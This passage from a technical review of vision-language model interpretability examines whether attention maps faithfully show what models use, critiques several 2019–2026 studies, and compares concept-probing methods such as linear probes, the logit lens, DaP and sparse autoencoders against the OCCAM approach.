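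Yamamoto and colleagues found the same kind of gradient in images of 4 by 4 pixels and in a small model that generates text, but left open whether it occurs in large VLMs. In large models, heads in the language model may not need to work out left and right from positions. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored only the horizontal positions that the vision encoder assigns to patches of a photograph, without changing its pixels. Three VLMs then answered 84.3% to 93.2% of left–right questions the same way as they did for a flipped photograph. Mirroring the positions in the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of the answers tested.

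These high percentages partly reflect general disruption, because the questions had only two possible answers and shifting the positions by half the image's width also changed most answers. Still, the large contrast between the encoder and the language model suggests that the patch vectors already contain left–right information when they reach the language model, and that its relation heads mainly select and pass on this information. When Stöhr and colleagues patched the vision encoder's heads one at a time, none noticeably affected the answer, so the encoder's role may be spread too widely for a search over single heads to find.

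## Whether attention shows what the network uses

Attention can fall on the red sphere even when the network gets its answer some other way. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network used to reach its answer. People often treat attention maps as explanations, but a map may support any of three different claims:

- *Attention falls on the right object.* Researchers check this by comparing the attention with regions that people have marked.
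- *The answer depends on that attention.* Researchers hide the attended region or alter the attention, and see whether the answer changes more than it does after a random change of the same size.
- *Attention predicts whether the answer is right.* Researchers compare the attention behind many right and wrong answers.

Attention can show which object a model's answers depend on without showing which answers are correct. In an invented example, a model always attends to the right object and answers 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Hiding the object lowers this to 500, which is chance, so the answers depend on the object. But attention can't be used to predict which 200 answers are wrong, because the model attends to the right object every time.

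In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions, mainly for models that process text. As *AnswerMap* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention distributions can lead to the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that attention predicts only noisily which inputs matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with "Attention is not not Explanation". A network may still have used its attention distribution even if a different one would have led to the same prediction. But if many distributions lead to the same answer, a plausible-looking attention map is weak evidence of what determined that answer.

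### Modules with named jobs

Neural module networks make it easier to check whether attention falls on the right objects, because each module has a named task. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested such networks on NLVR2, a dataset for judging whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the network finds the dogs, keeps the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. The find and filter modules give each detected box a probability of being one of the objects they should select. These probabilities play much the same role as OCCAM's attention, although they don't have to sum to one.

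The basic network learned only from whether its final answer was correct. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the right program for each sentence, so parsing errors could not affect the results. For 536 examples, experts marked the boxes that each module should select. A module selected any box to which it gave a probability above 0.5, and a selection counted as correct if the box overlapped closely enough with a marked one. Because the detector's boxes did not always fit the marked ones, the best possible F1 was 0.89.

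| Version of the network | Accuracy | F1 of its modules |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small module, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small module, extra supervision | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small module, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had the least faithful modules. Its precision and recall both averaged 0.39, but its F1 was only 0.11, which means that examples with high precision tended to have low recall and vice versa. This happens when modules select far too few boxes or far too many. The version's accuracy almost matched the 71.7% reached by LXMERT, a transformer without modules, even though its modules performed their named functions poorly.

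### Work done by the wrong module

One cause was the counting module. In the most accurate version, it received the boxes' visual vectors as well as their probabilities, and it was powerful enough to learn to find and filter objects itself. Training therefore did little to make the earlier modules do this. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the network still correctly counted three objects.

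Adding up the probabilities prevents this, because the count can only be right if the earlier modules are. But it also counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object, and it may count an object twice if its boxes overlap. The small counting module that Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett designed for split attention corrects both problems with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual vectors.

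The other cause was that word vectors carried context from other words. In a transformer, the vector for "car" in "red car" may also contain "red". A module that should find all the cars may then find only the red ones, so the filter for "red" has nothing to remove. In another example, a module that should have found llamas selected none. The sentence contained the word "eating" but none of the llamas in the picture were eating, so Subramanian and colleagues suspect that the module was selecting only llamas that were eating. Removing the other words before computing the vector fixed this example. Across the dataset, it raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

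The extra supervision came from GQA. Subramanian and colleagues first trained the find and filter modules on questions such as "Are there any red cars?", with labels showing which boxes were correct. This improved the F1 without lowering accuracy, but it requires the kind of concept labels that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid. Even with both changes, the F1 was only about half of the maximum possible score of 0.89.

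Faithful modules did not help the network generalise either. In tests with longer programs or new combinations of modules, the least faithful network tended to do best. But in a similar network that answered questions about text, supervising the modules raised its F1 score on unfamiliar question types from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100.

OCCAM avoids some of these problems. Its word vectors carry no context and its object vectors contain no information from the question, whereas LXMERT had already mixed the sentence into the box vectors it passed to the counting module. But OCCAM's later units receive full visual features, so they could do some of the selecting that attention is meant to do. Suppose one number in each object's vector were 1 for red objects and 0 for all others. If the network spread its attention evenly over all twelve slots, two red objects would give an average of 2/12, because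 empty slots contain only zeros. The output unit could then count the red objects even though attention had not selected them. The two peaks in the logits for property words suggest that OCCAM's read unit learns to separate objects, but not that every answer relies on this separation.

### Hiding what the model attends to

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points for PaliGemma-3B. They conclude that attention is causally necessary, but they do not report the effect of masking a random 30% of the patches. Some of the loss may simply come from removing almost a third of the picture.

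*AnswerMap* includes the missing comparison for another VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B. The test divides each picture into 64 cells, greys out the eight with the most attention, and records how many previously correct answers change. It repeats this with eight random cells and with the cells chosen by two other methods. One is occlusion, which hides one cell at a time and measures the effect on the answer. The other, also called AnswerMap, shows the model each row and column separately and asks whether it contains what the question is about.

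| Cells greyed out | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Most attention (best layer) | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Chosen by occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Chosen by AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |

On TextVQA, where the answer is usually some text in the photograph, hiding the attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random cells. On GQA, hiding the attended cells changed no more answers than hiding random ones. Other parts of the picture clearly mattered for GQA, because hiding the cells chosen by occlusion or AnswerMap changed several times as many answers.

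This is a poor result for a whole layer's attention, but a layer's map may consist mostly of attention sinks. In a separate test, *AnswerMap* compared the attention with the location the model gave when asked to locate an object. Even the best layer did worse than chance in Qwen3-VL-4B (AUC 0.38), though the best layer in the 8B version reached 0.63.

Intervening on carefully chosen heads gives better evidence of dependence. As the previous section described, Kadir and Sonntag found that blocking the image attention of selected heads had a much larger effect than doing the same to random heads. It had practically no effect on questions that the model could answer from text alone, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model overall. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing 50 of a VLM's top vision heads made its captions rely heavily on generic language patterns.

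In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) left the picture unchanged and replaced the attention scores in some heads and layers with random noise. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, replacing the scores in a middle group of heads in layers 21 to 27 raised accuracy on a large multiple-choice benchmark from 66.8% to 67.8%. They conclude that much of the attention in vision–language models is redundant.

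That is true of the heads and layers they chose, but they chose them by trying several options on this benchmark. Replacing the scores of all heads in the same layers lowered accuracy to 30.1%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise in layers 18 to 23 did not lower accuracy, while noise in layers 2 to 7 lowered it from 48.7% to 36.3%. A redundant head's attention map could look convincing without affecting the answer.

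Hiding a region can also understate its importance. If a picture shows six white sheep, a model that relied on one of them to name their colour can still give the same answer from the other five when that one is hidden. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the hidden region.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues also tested whether focused attention goes with correct answers. For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and all words of the answer, which left a share mⱼ for each image patch j. They measured how spread out this attention was by its entropy,

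H = −Σⱼ mⱼ ln mⱼ.

LLaVA-1.5-7B divides a picture into 576 patches, so the entropy of its attention ranges from 0, when one patch gets all the attention, to 6.36, when every patch gets the same amount. Another measure was the number of separate clusters the strongest attention formed.

Across 3,090 questions and three VLMs, correctness had almost no correlation with entropy (−0.012) or the number of clusters (0.001). Both 95% confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations, but from the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

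The questions covered the presence of objects, counting, spatial relations and open-ended reasoning, and the best shape of attention depends on the question. Attention should form one cluster for a question about one dog and three for a question about three players, while a question about the weather may require attention to the whole scene. Opposite patterns could therefore cancel out when the questions are pooled. Pooling cannot be the full explanation, because the measures did no better than guessing on questions about the presence of objects alone (AUC 0.50 for all three models).

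Attention maps contain some information about whether an answer is correct. Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.725. Unlike entropy, a full map shows which parts of the picture received attention. A person who judges a heatmap by how focused it looks misses most of this information.

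### Attention near the relevant object

Xi and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is present in a photograph, and compared 100 correct answers with 100 wrong ones. They drew a link between two image patches whenever at least 10% of one patch's attention went to the other, then calculated the share of links that touched the named object. This share averaged 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for wrong ones.

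Both results could be correct, because the two studies measured different things. Mann and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention from the answer's words to the image, or how spread out it was, regardless of where it fell. Xi and colleagues measured whether the attention between image patches involved the right place. If one model focuses tightly on a dog and another equally tightly on the wall behind it, their entropies are the same, but their shares of attention on the dog are very different.

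The difference that Xi and colleagues found may also be due to object size. Large objects cover more patches, so more links touch them by chance, and they are probably easier to recognise. If links joined patches at random, an object covering a share p of the picture would be touched by 1 − (1 − p)² of them. This gives 4.2% for an object covering 2.1% of the picture and 13.1% for one covering 6.8%. A difference in object size could thus produce both averages without any difference in how the model directs its attention.

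POPE also includes questions about objects that are not in the picture, which have no region to measure. Xi and colleagues do not explain how they handled these questions. Counting them as 0% would widen the gap if they were more common among the wrong answers. A better test would compare right and wrong answers to questions about visible objects of similar size and report how much the two groups overlap, since a difference between averages does not show how well the measure predicts whether a single answer is right.

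### Right region, wrong answer

VLMs can attend to the right evidence and still give a wrong answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pictures in which people had marked the evidence needed for each answer. In the deeper layers, patches with evidence received more attention than other patches even when the answer was wrong. Attention in the best layers of six VLMs distinguished the two kinds of patch with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.85.

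Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of each picture that received little attention from these layers and asked the question again. This raised the share of exact matches with the reference answers by 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points in four models from the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families. The models had evidently attended to information that they did not fully use the first time. A LLaVA-NeXT model gained the most, 11.1 points, but this is weaker evidence because the darkening was based on Qwen2.5-VL's attention instead of LLaVA's own. All four tasks involved reading text in images, so the results may not carry over to questions about colours or shapes.

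In a counting example from Mann and colleagues, LLaVA's attention formed three clusters for a picture with three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with 92% probability. In another case, PaliGemma's attention was sharply focused on a dog, but the model wrongly answered that the dog was not wearing a collar. That example is less clear, because attention to the dog need not include attention to its collar.

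*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases closer to the property words in this report, where attention landed on the correct region but the model's text gave that region the wrong attribute. The MAC network that called a grey cylinder a cube made the same kind of mistake in a much simpler setting.

Attention only selects and combines vectors, so an error can arise before or after it. The image encoder may have put the wrong colour into a vector, or later layers may process a correct vector wrongly. In the three VLMs Mann and colleagues studied, the parts of the network that process each token separately, rather than attention, produced 48% to 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead at the layer that mattered most. An attention map therefore does not show much of the computation that determines the answer.

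### What this means for extracted concepts

Sharp attention did not indicate correct answers in VLMs, but this does little harm to OCCAM's method. To extract "red", researchers need red objects to get higher logits than other objects across many pictures, whether or not the attention reveals which of the network's answers are wrong. But it would be a mistake to keep only the pictures with the sharpest attention in the hope of getting cleaner labels.

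Concept extraction needs to test whether the word describes the objects with high logits, as well as whether those objects are relevant to the question. A test against marked regions checks only relevance. A network that attends to a green apple to answer "Is the apple red?" would pass that test, even if the extraction method then labeled the apple "red" because of its high logit.

High accuracy on questions cannot replace such a test, as the module network with 71.2% accuracy shows. The test should also score each word separately. In Subramanian and colleagues' most faithful network, the find module had an average F1 of 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins. Concepts for rare words may be much less reliable than an average over common words suggests.

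Researchers also have to intervene before they can claim that the network uses a concept. The replacement test does not show whether it does, because the test involved retraining the reasoning module before measuring accuracy. In one direct test, researchers would show OCCAM a picture containing a red metal sphere and a blue rubber cube and ask what the red thing is made of. At the step where the network attends to "red", they would swap the logits of the two objects. If the answer depends on this attention, it should change from "metal" to "rubber". Swapping the logits of two irrelevant objects should not change the answer.

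This would show that the answer depends on the attention, but the network might have picked out the sphere by something other than its colour. To test the concept, researchers could alter the sphere's vector so that its logit for "red" falls just below the cut-off and its logits for "sphere" and "metal" stay the same. A network that uses the extracted concept should then stop treating the sphere as red. The altered vector should stay close to those of real objects, because an unnatural one could change the answer for unrelated reasons.

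## How attention compares with other ways of probing for concepts

Besides examining attention, researchers can look for concepts by training a classifier on a network's internal vectors, examining its individual units, or using its output layer to translate a vector into words. These methods differ in the labels they need and in the source of the words they use to name concepts. Only some of them test whether the network uses the concepts they find.

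### Attention weights against layer vectors

In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) compared attention with internal vectors, known as embeddings, in two early vision-language transformers. UNITER passes image regions and words through the same twelve layers, while LXMERT processes them separately before combining them. Cao and colleagues trained one classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads and another on the embeddings from a single layer.

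For a pair of items i and j, such as an image region and a phrase, the attention classifier computes a score for each possible label:

Σₖ [wₖ αₖ(i→j) + uₖ αₖ(j→i)].

Here αₖ(i→j) is the attention weight that head k gives from i to j, and training sets wₖ and uₖ. (The printed formula has the same direction in both terms, presumably by mistake.) The embedding classifier uses the two items' vectors, eᵢ and eⱼ:

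w · (W₁eᵢ ⊙ W₂eⱼ).

The first two tasks used captioned photographs in which people had linked phrases to image regions. One was to detect whether a phrase matched a region, and the other was to name the type of a matching pair, such as people, clothing or animals. The other two tasks concerned relations between two image regions. The results for UNITER were:

| Task | Chance | Attention, untrained network | Attention, trained network | Embeddings, best layer |
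|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the phrase match the region? | 50.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.1% |
| What type of link is it? | 12.5% | 58.0% | 75.1% | 94.3% |
| Are the two regions related? | 50.0% | 50.0% | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Which relation is it? | 3.3% | 11.4% | 24.7% | 56.6% |

Attention and embeddings were both poor at matching phrases to regions. Attention scored 52.04%, barely above chance, and the three embedding layers shown in the main results scored 57% to 59%. Both methods were far better at naming the type of link, where attention scored 75.10% and embeddings scored about 94%.

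These higher scores are less impressive than they look. Cao and colleagues warn that the text embeddings may leak the answer, since a phrase about a guard in a white hat already indicates that the region shows a person. Training also added only about 17 points to the score for UNITER's attention. The untrained model already scored 58.0%, possibly because some types are much more common than others. In LXMERT, training lowered the attention score from 66.0% to 54.5%.

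The embedding classifier was also much larger. Its matrices W₁ and W₂ contain about 1.2 million learned weights, while the attention classifier has 288 per label. Some of the advantage of embeddings may therefore come from the classifier's size.

### Relations between image regions

Cao and colleagues also looked for single heads that respond to related regions. For each relation, they found the head with the highest average attention between the two regions, then did the same for random pairs of regions. In UNITER, the highest average for "wearing" was 0.311, compared with 0.049 for random pairs. It was 0.200 compared with 0.055 for "holds", and 0.154 compared with 0.055 for "on".

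The first head in layer 10 gave the highest attention for "wearing", "holds", "on" and "eating", so it may detect that two regions are related, rather than how. This fits the classifier results, in which attention was fairly good at detecting a relation (69.8%) but much worse at naming it (24.7%).

The differences were smaller for links between regions and phrases. Attention from a region to its matching phrase averaged 0.285 for animals, compared with 0.139 for a random phrase. For body parts, the averages were 0.108 and 0.084. From phrases to regions, attention for clothing averaged 0.040 for both matching and random regions. A higher average for matching pairs also does not mean that attention can classify individual pairs. Cao and colleagues suggest that attention patterns vary so much between types of link that no single rule can detect them all.

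Embeddings were much better than attention at naming relations, but much of their information seems to have come from the captions, which may simply state that a man is wearing a hat. When Cao and colleagues paired each image with an unrelated caption, UNITER's best embedding score fell from 56.6% to 37.7%. The image features had scored 36.4% before they entered UNITER, so almost all of the improvement disappeared. The score for attention was lower but depended less on the caption, falling only from 24.7% to 23.6%.

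These results apply only partly to OCCAM. Cao and colleagues recorded attention weights from ordinary runs and used a classifier to identify the relation from them. OCCAM's two-step query specifies the relation word and uses raw logits, whereas no head in UNITER received a query for "left" alone.

A more recent comparison also favours internal vectors. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether four VLMs would correctly answer factual questions about things they had recognised in photographs. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scored 29.6 out of 100. Internal vectors from the last eight tokens of the prompt scored 62.7, and attention weights from the same tokens scored 50.5. Combining the two scored only 55.3, apparently because the added attention weights made the classifier overfit. The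 comparison did not test attention to the image, since the attention weights covered only a few nearby prompt tokens.

### Linear probes and control tasks

A linear probe for "red" takes an object's vector v and computes

p = σ(w · v + b),

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples.

A probe trained on few labels can learn the wrong information. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on image vectors in Qwen3-VL-4B, using 16 labelled photographs for each of four common values of an attribute, such as colour. The probes scored 55.0% on colour, 63.6% on material and 51.9% on shape, while the model itself scored 90.0%, 89.5% and 74.2% when asked directly. The probes did better than the model at naming objects, scoring 86.8% against 82.3%. De Senneville and colleagues explain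 that an object's identity dominates its vector, so a probe with few examples tends to learn identity instead of colour.

A probe trained on many labels may learn the task itself rather than reveal what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each distinct word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict these labels. Because the labels have no meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

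A control task for CLEVR could assign a random yes or no to each of the 96 kinds of object. If object vectors were sums of separate parts for colour, shape, size and material, they would vary in only about eleven directions, and a linear probe would fail on nearly all such assignments. But a linear probe could learn almost any assignment from 512 numbers if each kind of object had its own pattern, so even a linear probe can need this check.

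### Correct information behind a wrong answer

In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that what a probe can read from a model can differ from what the model answers. They showed VLMs rendered scenes with two objects and asked where one was relative to the other. In some cases, a model always answered correctly when the options were "left" and "right", but nearly always chose "behind" once they added it as a third option.

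They collected 55 such cases from seven models. In each case, the model was 100% accurate with two options, and adding a third lowered its accuracy by at least 80 percentage points. For each model, they trained a linear probe on the last token's vector in 800 questions the model had answered correctly. They then tested the probe on different scenes in which the model had chosen the added option.

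Across 7,443 wrong answers, the probes recovered the true relation with an average accuracy of 0.998, compared with 0.25 for chance. This average is taken at each model's best layer, but every probe already scored above 0.92 at the first layer. When Ma and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank ones and retrained the probes, accuracy fell to 0.137, so the information had come from the pictures rather than the wording of the questions.

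In another control, they shuffled the training labels, and accuracy on new scenes fell to 0.245. This is weaker evidence than a control task like Hewitt and Liang's would provide. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score near chance on the true labels however powerful it is, so we can learn little about the probe's capacity from this result. The blank pictures and the separation of training and test scenes are stronger evidence.

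A vector can contain the information needed for the right answer, but other information in it can outweigh that and make the model answer wrongly. Suppose one entry r in a vector is 1 if an object is on the left and −1 if it is behind, and another entry s is 1 whenever "behind" is an option. If the model's preference for "left" over "behind" is r − 2s, an object on the left gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the model answers "behind". A probe that reads only r still identifies the object's position correctly every time.

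Other experiments by Ma and colleagues support this explanation. Adding an unrelated word, such as "violin", lowered accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points, while adding the direction lowered it by 97.8. In InternVL2-1B, setting 100 of the 896 numbers in the added word's vector to zero at one layer restored accuracy to more than 80%. Fine-tuning only the language model, with the vision encoder fixed, raised average three-option accuracy from 2.2% to 91.7%. The models evidently had the visual information they needed, but the added word outweighed it.

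When the models answered correctly with two options but wrongly with three, their attention maps looked nearly the same in both cases (average correlation 0.978), so an attention map would not have revealed the error.

Ma and colleagues chose extreme cases in simple scenes, so 0.998 is not a typical figure for VLM errors. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied pictures in which the correct count differed from the familiar one, such as an animal with an extra leg. It examined cases where two Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar number. A middle-layer probe gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Later layers then favoured the familiar number.

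Vo and colleagues describe two 2025 studies which concluded that VLMs sometimes recognise a person or place too late, after the layers that would recall facts about it. In Vo and colleagues' own tests, 13% to 21% of answers were wrong even though the model recognised the subject and could answer once the question named it.

### Directions and individual units

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a test of the network's response to a linear probe. Researchers collect examples of a concept, such as striped objects, along with random examples, and train a linear classifier to separate their internal vectors. The classifier's weights give a direction v that points towards "striped". For an input with internal vector h and an output score f, such as the score for "zebra", the sensitivity is

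S = ∇f(h) · v.

A positive S means that making h slightly more "striped" would raise the "zebra" score. Researchers calculate how often S is positive for pictures of zebras, then repeat the test with directions learned from random examples. The test shows how the network responds to the chosen direction, but that direction may also capture anything else that distinguishes the striped examples from the others. For example, if all the striped examples are animals, the direction may partly represent "animal".

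A stronger test is to move the vector along the direction and see whether the answer changes. De Senneville and colleagues did this with directions from trained probes. Steering made Qwen3-VL-4B name the chosen colour in 26.0% of cases when the probes were trained on 16 labelled examples for each seen colour, and in 57.0% when they were trained on 256. A direction can therefore be good enough for recognising a colour but poor at changing what the model perceives.

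Network dissection starts from individual units instead of directions. David Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a map of where in the picture it is active. They kept the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations and compared the active area A with the area B that people had marked as showing a concept. The measure was the overlap divided by the combined area:

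IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

In a hypothetical example, if a unit is active on 200 pixels, the red area covers 300, and the two overlap on 100, the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. If the overlap is large enough, the unit is named after the best-matching concept.

Dissection needs detailed labels, sometimes for every pixel, and it can miss a concept that the network spreads across many units. Its fixed percentile also doesn't account for differences in how common concepts are, a weakness already discussed for OCCAM's logits. Wang and colleagues mention network dissection as related work but do not apply it to OCCAM. OCCAM's query combines all 512 numbers in an object's vector, so it can find "red" even if no single number represents it.

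### The logit lens

Linear probes and network dissection can find only concepts that someone has labelled. The logit lens, which WISH uses to score words, relies on the model's own vocabulary instead. It compares a vector a from an earlier layer with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, as the model normally does with its final vector:

softmax(W_U norm(a)).

W_U contains the vocabulary vectors, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. If "bicycle" gets a high score at an image patch, the patch's vector already resembles the vector the model would produce just before writing "bicycle".

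The method needs no training or labels, but it works poorly in early layers, whose vectors have a different format from those in the final layers. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, corrected for this using attention heads that read text in images. Normally these heads pass on a word such as "bike" from a sign. When the researchers forced the heads to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers".

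If a head attends to a vector a, it adds W_O W_V a to the model's state, where W_V and W_O are learned matrices. Feucht and colleagues summed W_O W_V over the 10% of heads that contributed most to reading text, applied the resulting matrix to image vectors, and then used the ordinary logit lens. This lens gave interpretable words from the first layer onwards. Its maps for named objects in Qwen3-VL-8B averaged an IoU of 0.190, against 0.161 for the plain lens and 0.167 for a lens made from random heads. The gain was small, and all three lenses located objects poorly.

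In OCCAM, Wang and colleagues read the logits that determine where the network attends, while Feucht and colleagues use the matrices that determine what a head passes on from there. Feucht's group also edited image vectors with these matrices to test for causal effects. After one edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod on a plant stem.

### A current counterpart to OCCAM's query

de Senneville and colleagues introduce another alternative, Decoder-as-a-Probe (DaP), which asks how a small change in an object's vector would affect the model's answer. Researchers choose a question, such as which word best describes the object's colour, and average the derivatives over a few pictures. This gives a matrix J, and the score for word t is

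z_t = w_t · J(v − v₀),

where v is the average vector of the object's patches, v₀ is the average over the sample and w_t is the word's vocabulary vector. Like OCCAM's query, this produces a weighted sum of the numbers in an object's vector, and the trained network supplies the weights. Neither method needs people to label objects with the concept, although DaP needs to know which patches belong to the object.

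With 16 pictures of each seen colour, DaP identified the correct colour out of four 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the trained probe. It also scored 51.2% on colours absent from those pictures, which a trained probe cannot identify. Steering with DaP made the model output the chosen colour in 83.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the trained probe with 256 examples.

Like OCCAM, DaP has to deal with a constant for each word. These constants made "gray" start out about 49 times as probable as "silver", whatever the object looked like. De Senneville and colleagues remove the constants when comparing a fixed set of answers, while Wang and colleagues estimate a cut-off from each word's two peaks. Without a cut-off, DaP can choose the best of several colours but cannot decide from one score whether an object is red.

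The linear approximation is also rough. With the whole vocabulary as candidates, DaP's top word matched the model's answer in about a third of cases for colours, materials, shapes and activities. One of its top five words matched in 64.7% of cases for values in the sample and 51.6% for values outside it. A successful edit shows that a direction can influence the answer, but the direction captures only part of how the model reaches it.

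Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, average such derivatives over many questions to make a general lens for the vision encoder and the language model. The lens can extract words such as "bicycle" or a colour from individual patches. One of their controls shows that a word's high rank may not come from the picture. In a question about a skateboarding move, the correct word, "grind", ranked ninth in the vocabulary when the model had neither the picture nor a written clue. Adding either one raised it to first.

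### Sparse dictionaries

An internal vector usually represents many things at once. Sparse dictionary methods try to split it into a few meaningful parts, each with its own direction. A sparse autoencoder learns these directions from large numbers of unlabelled vectors:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b)

x̂ = W_d f

Here x is the original vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes x̂ close to x while penalising the entries of f so that most are zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of f measures how strongly that direction is present in x.

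A sparse autoencoder can reveal a visual distinction that has no word in the questions, which OCCAM's method cannot. But the directions it finds have no names, so someone has to inspect the pictures that activate each one or use another system to describe them. De Senneville and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders are often unstable to train and that their directions have limited value for steering, though the team did not compare one with DaP.

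A dictionary made of vocabulary directions avoids the naming problem. Huang and Wang add one word direction at a time, as Head Pursuit does, but they reconstruct a VLM's internal state after subtracting the average state for other concepts. For a picture of a bicycle, the first 15 selected tokens included "bicycle", "bike" and "road", and later ones included "riders" and "gravel".

Such a list mixes words for a concept with words merely associated with it. For the Canadian flag, "maple" ranked only 116th by lens score but was among the five words with the largest weights in the reconstruction. Wang and colleagues treat words as synonyms only if they describe nearly the same objects, which should separate "bicycle" from "road" even though the two often appear together.

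Huang and Wang test whether a concept's directions causally affect the answer by replacing the part of the state that lies along those directions with the corresponding part from another run. If a question asks for the capital of the country whose flag is shown, replacing Canada with Australia should change the answer from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". They report that these replacements can redirect answers that require several steps of reasoning, and that larger sets of directions generally have stronger effects.

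### Concepts built in from the start

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* describes a network, NS-CL, that makes later extraction unnecessary. Like OCCAM, it learns from pictures, questions and answers. But it represents each concept explicitly, with a learned vector for "cube", for example, and a learned function that extracts an object's shape. The probability that an object with vector v is a cube is

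P(cube) = σ((cos(ShapeOf(v), c_cube) − γ) / τ),

where cos measures how similar the two vectors' directions are, and γ and τ are constants that shift and scale the result. For relations, the input is the vectors of two objects joined together.

NS-CL translates a question into a program and runs it using the probability that each object matches each concept. To count red cubes, it computes the probability that each object is red, then the probability that it is a cube, and adds up the objects that pass both filters. The answer depends on the concepts by design, so researchers do not have to infer from attention whether the network used them.

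On CLEVR, NS-CL classified object properties with about 99% accuracy. It was less accurate on relations, because no CLEVR question directly asks how two given objects are related. The same work also compared NS-CL with networks that have no explicit concepts, using simple questions such as how many red objects a picture contains. NS-CL averaged 98.7% on these questions and MAC averaged 95.9%. MAC was close behind on colours (98.0% against 99.0%) but further behind on materials (91.4% against 98.7%).

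These results are from 2019, and they required more built-in structure. Researchers supply a set of operations, such as filtering and counting, and separate functions for attributes such as shape. They also order the training questions from simple to complex. Wang and colleagues wanted the categories to emerge from a network without such structure.

Models with built-in concepts can still confuse properties that always occur together. On biased scenes like those that led MAC to classify a grey cylinder as a cube, directly learned concepts also classified shape by colour. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* needed a modified training method to correct this.

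### The methods side by side

| Method | What it reads | Labels it needs for concepts | Source of the words | Does it test cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCCAM's single-word query | Attention logits of objects | None | Training questions | No |
| Attention classifier | Attention weights between two items | Labelled pairs | The labels | No |
| Linear probe | Internal vectors | Examples of every concept | The labels | No |
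| Concept activation vector | Internal vectors and gradients | Examples of the concept | The researcher | Partly, for small changes |
| Network dissection | Individual units | Marked image regions | The labels | No |
| Logit lens | Internal vectors | None | Model's vocabulary | Only with an added edit |
| DaP | Object vectors, through derivatives | None; needs object masks | Model's vocabulary | Partly; edits test it directly |
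| Sparse autoencoder | Internal vectors | None to train | People or another system, afterwards | Only with an added edit |
| NS-CL | Its own concept probabilities | None | Training questions | Answers depend on concepts by design |

A method marked "None" can still rely on human knowledge. OCCAM's detector, for example, learned from annotated boxes, and a VLM's vocabulary vectors reflect an enormous amount of human text. This comparison leaves out the masking tests in the previous section because they test whether a region matters without identifying a concept in it.

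OCCAM's query is most useful when a network has an accessible attention step, the concepts have single-word names and labels are scarce. When labels are plentiful, a supervised probe is the obvious alternative. Comparing the two would also show how much accuracy the attention method loses by not using labels.

### The comparison missing from the OCCAM paper

The main text of the OCCAM paper does not compare attention with another probe on the same object vectors. Wang and colleagues check the recovered categories, replace visual vectors with concepts, and refer to a human study that used GloVe as the baseline. The main text also does not include a control task, an untrained version of the network, or a test of whether OCCAM's answers depend on the directions that the queries use.

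The missing experiment would be straightforward on CLEVR. Researchers would train OCCAM as before, freeze it and match each detected box to an object in the scene files. The 15,000 validation pictures contain roughly 100,000 objects with known properties. On these objects, they would compare:

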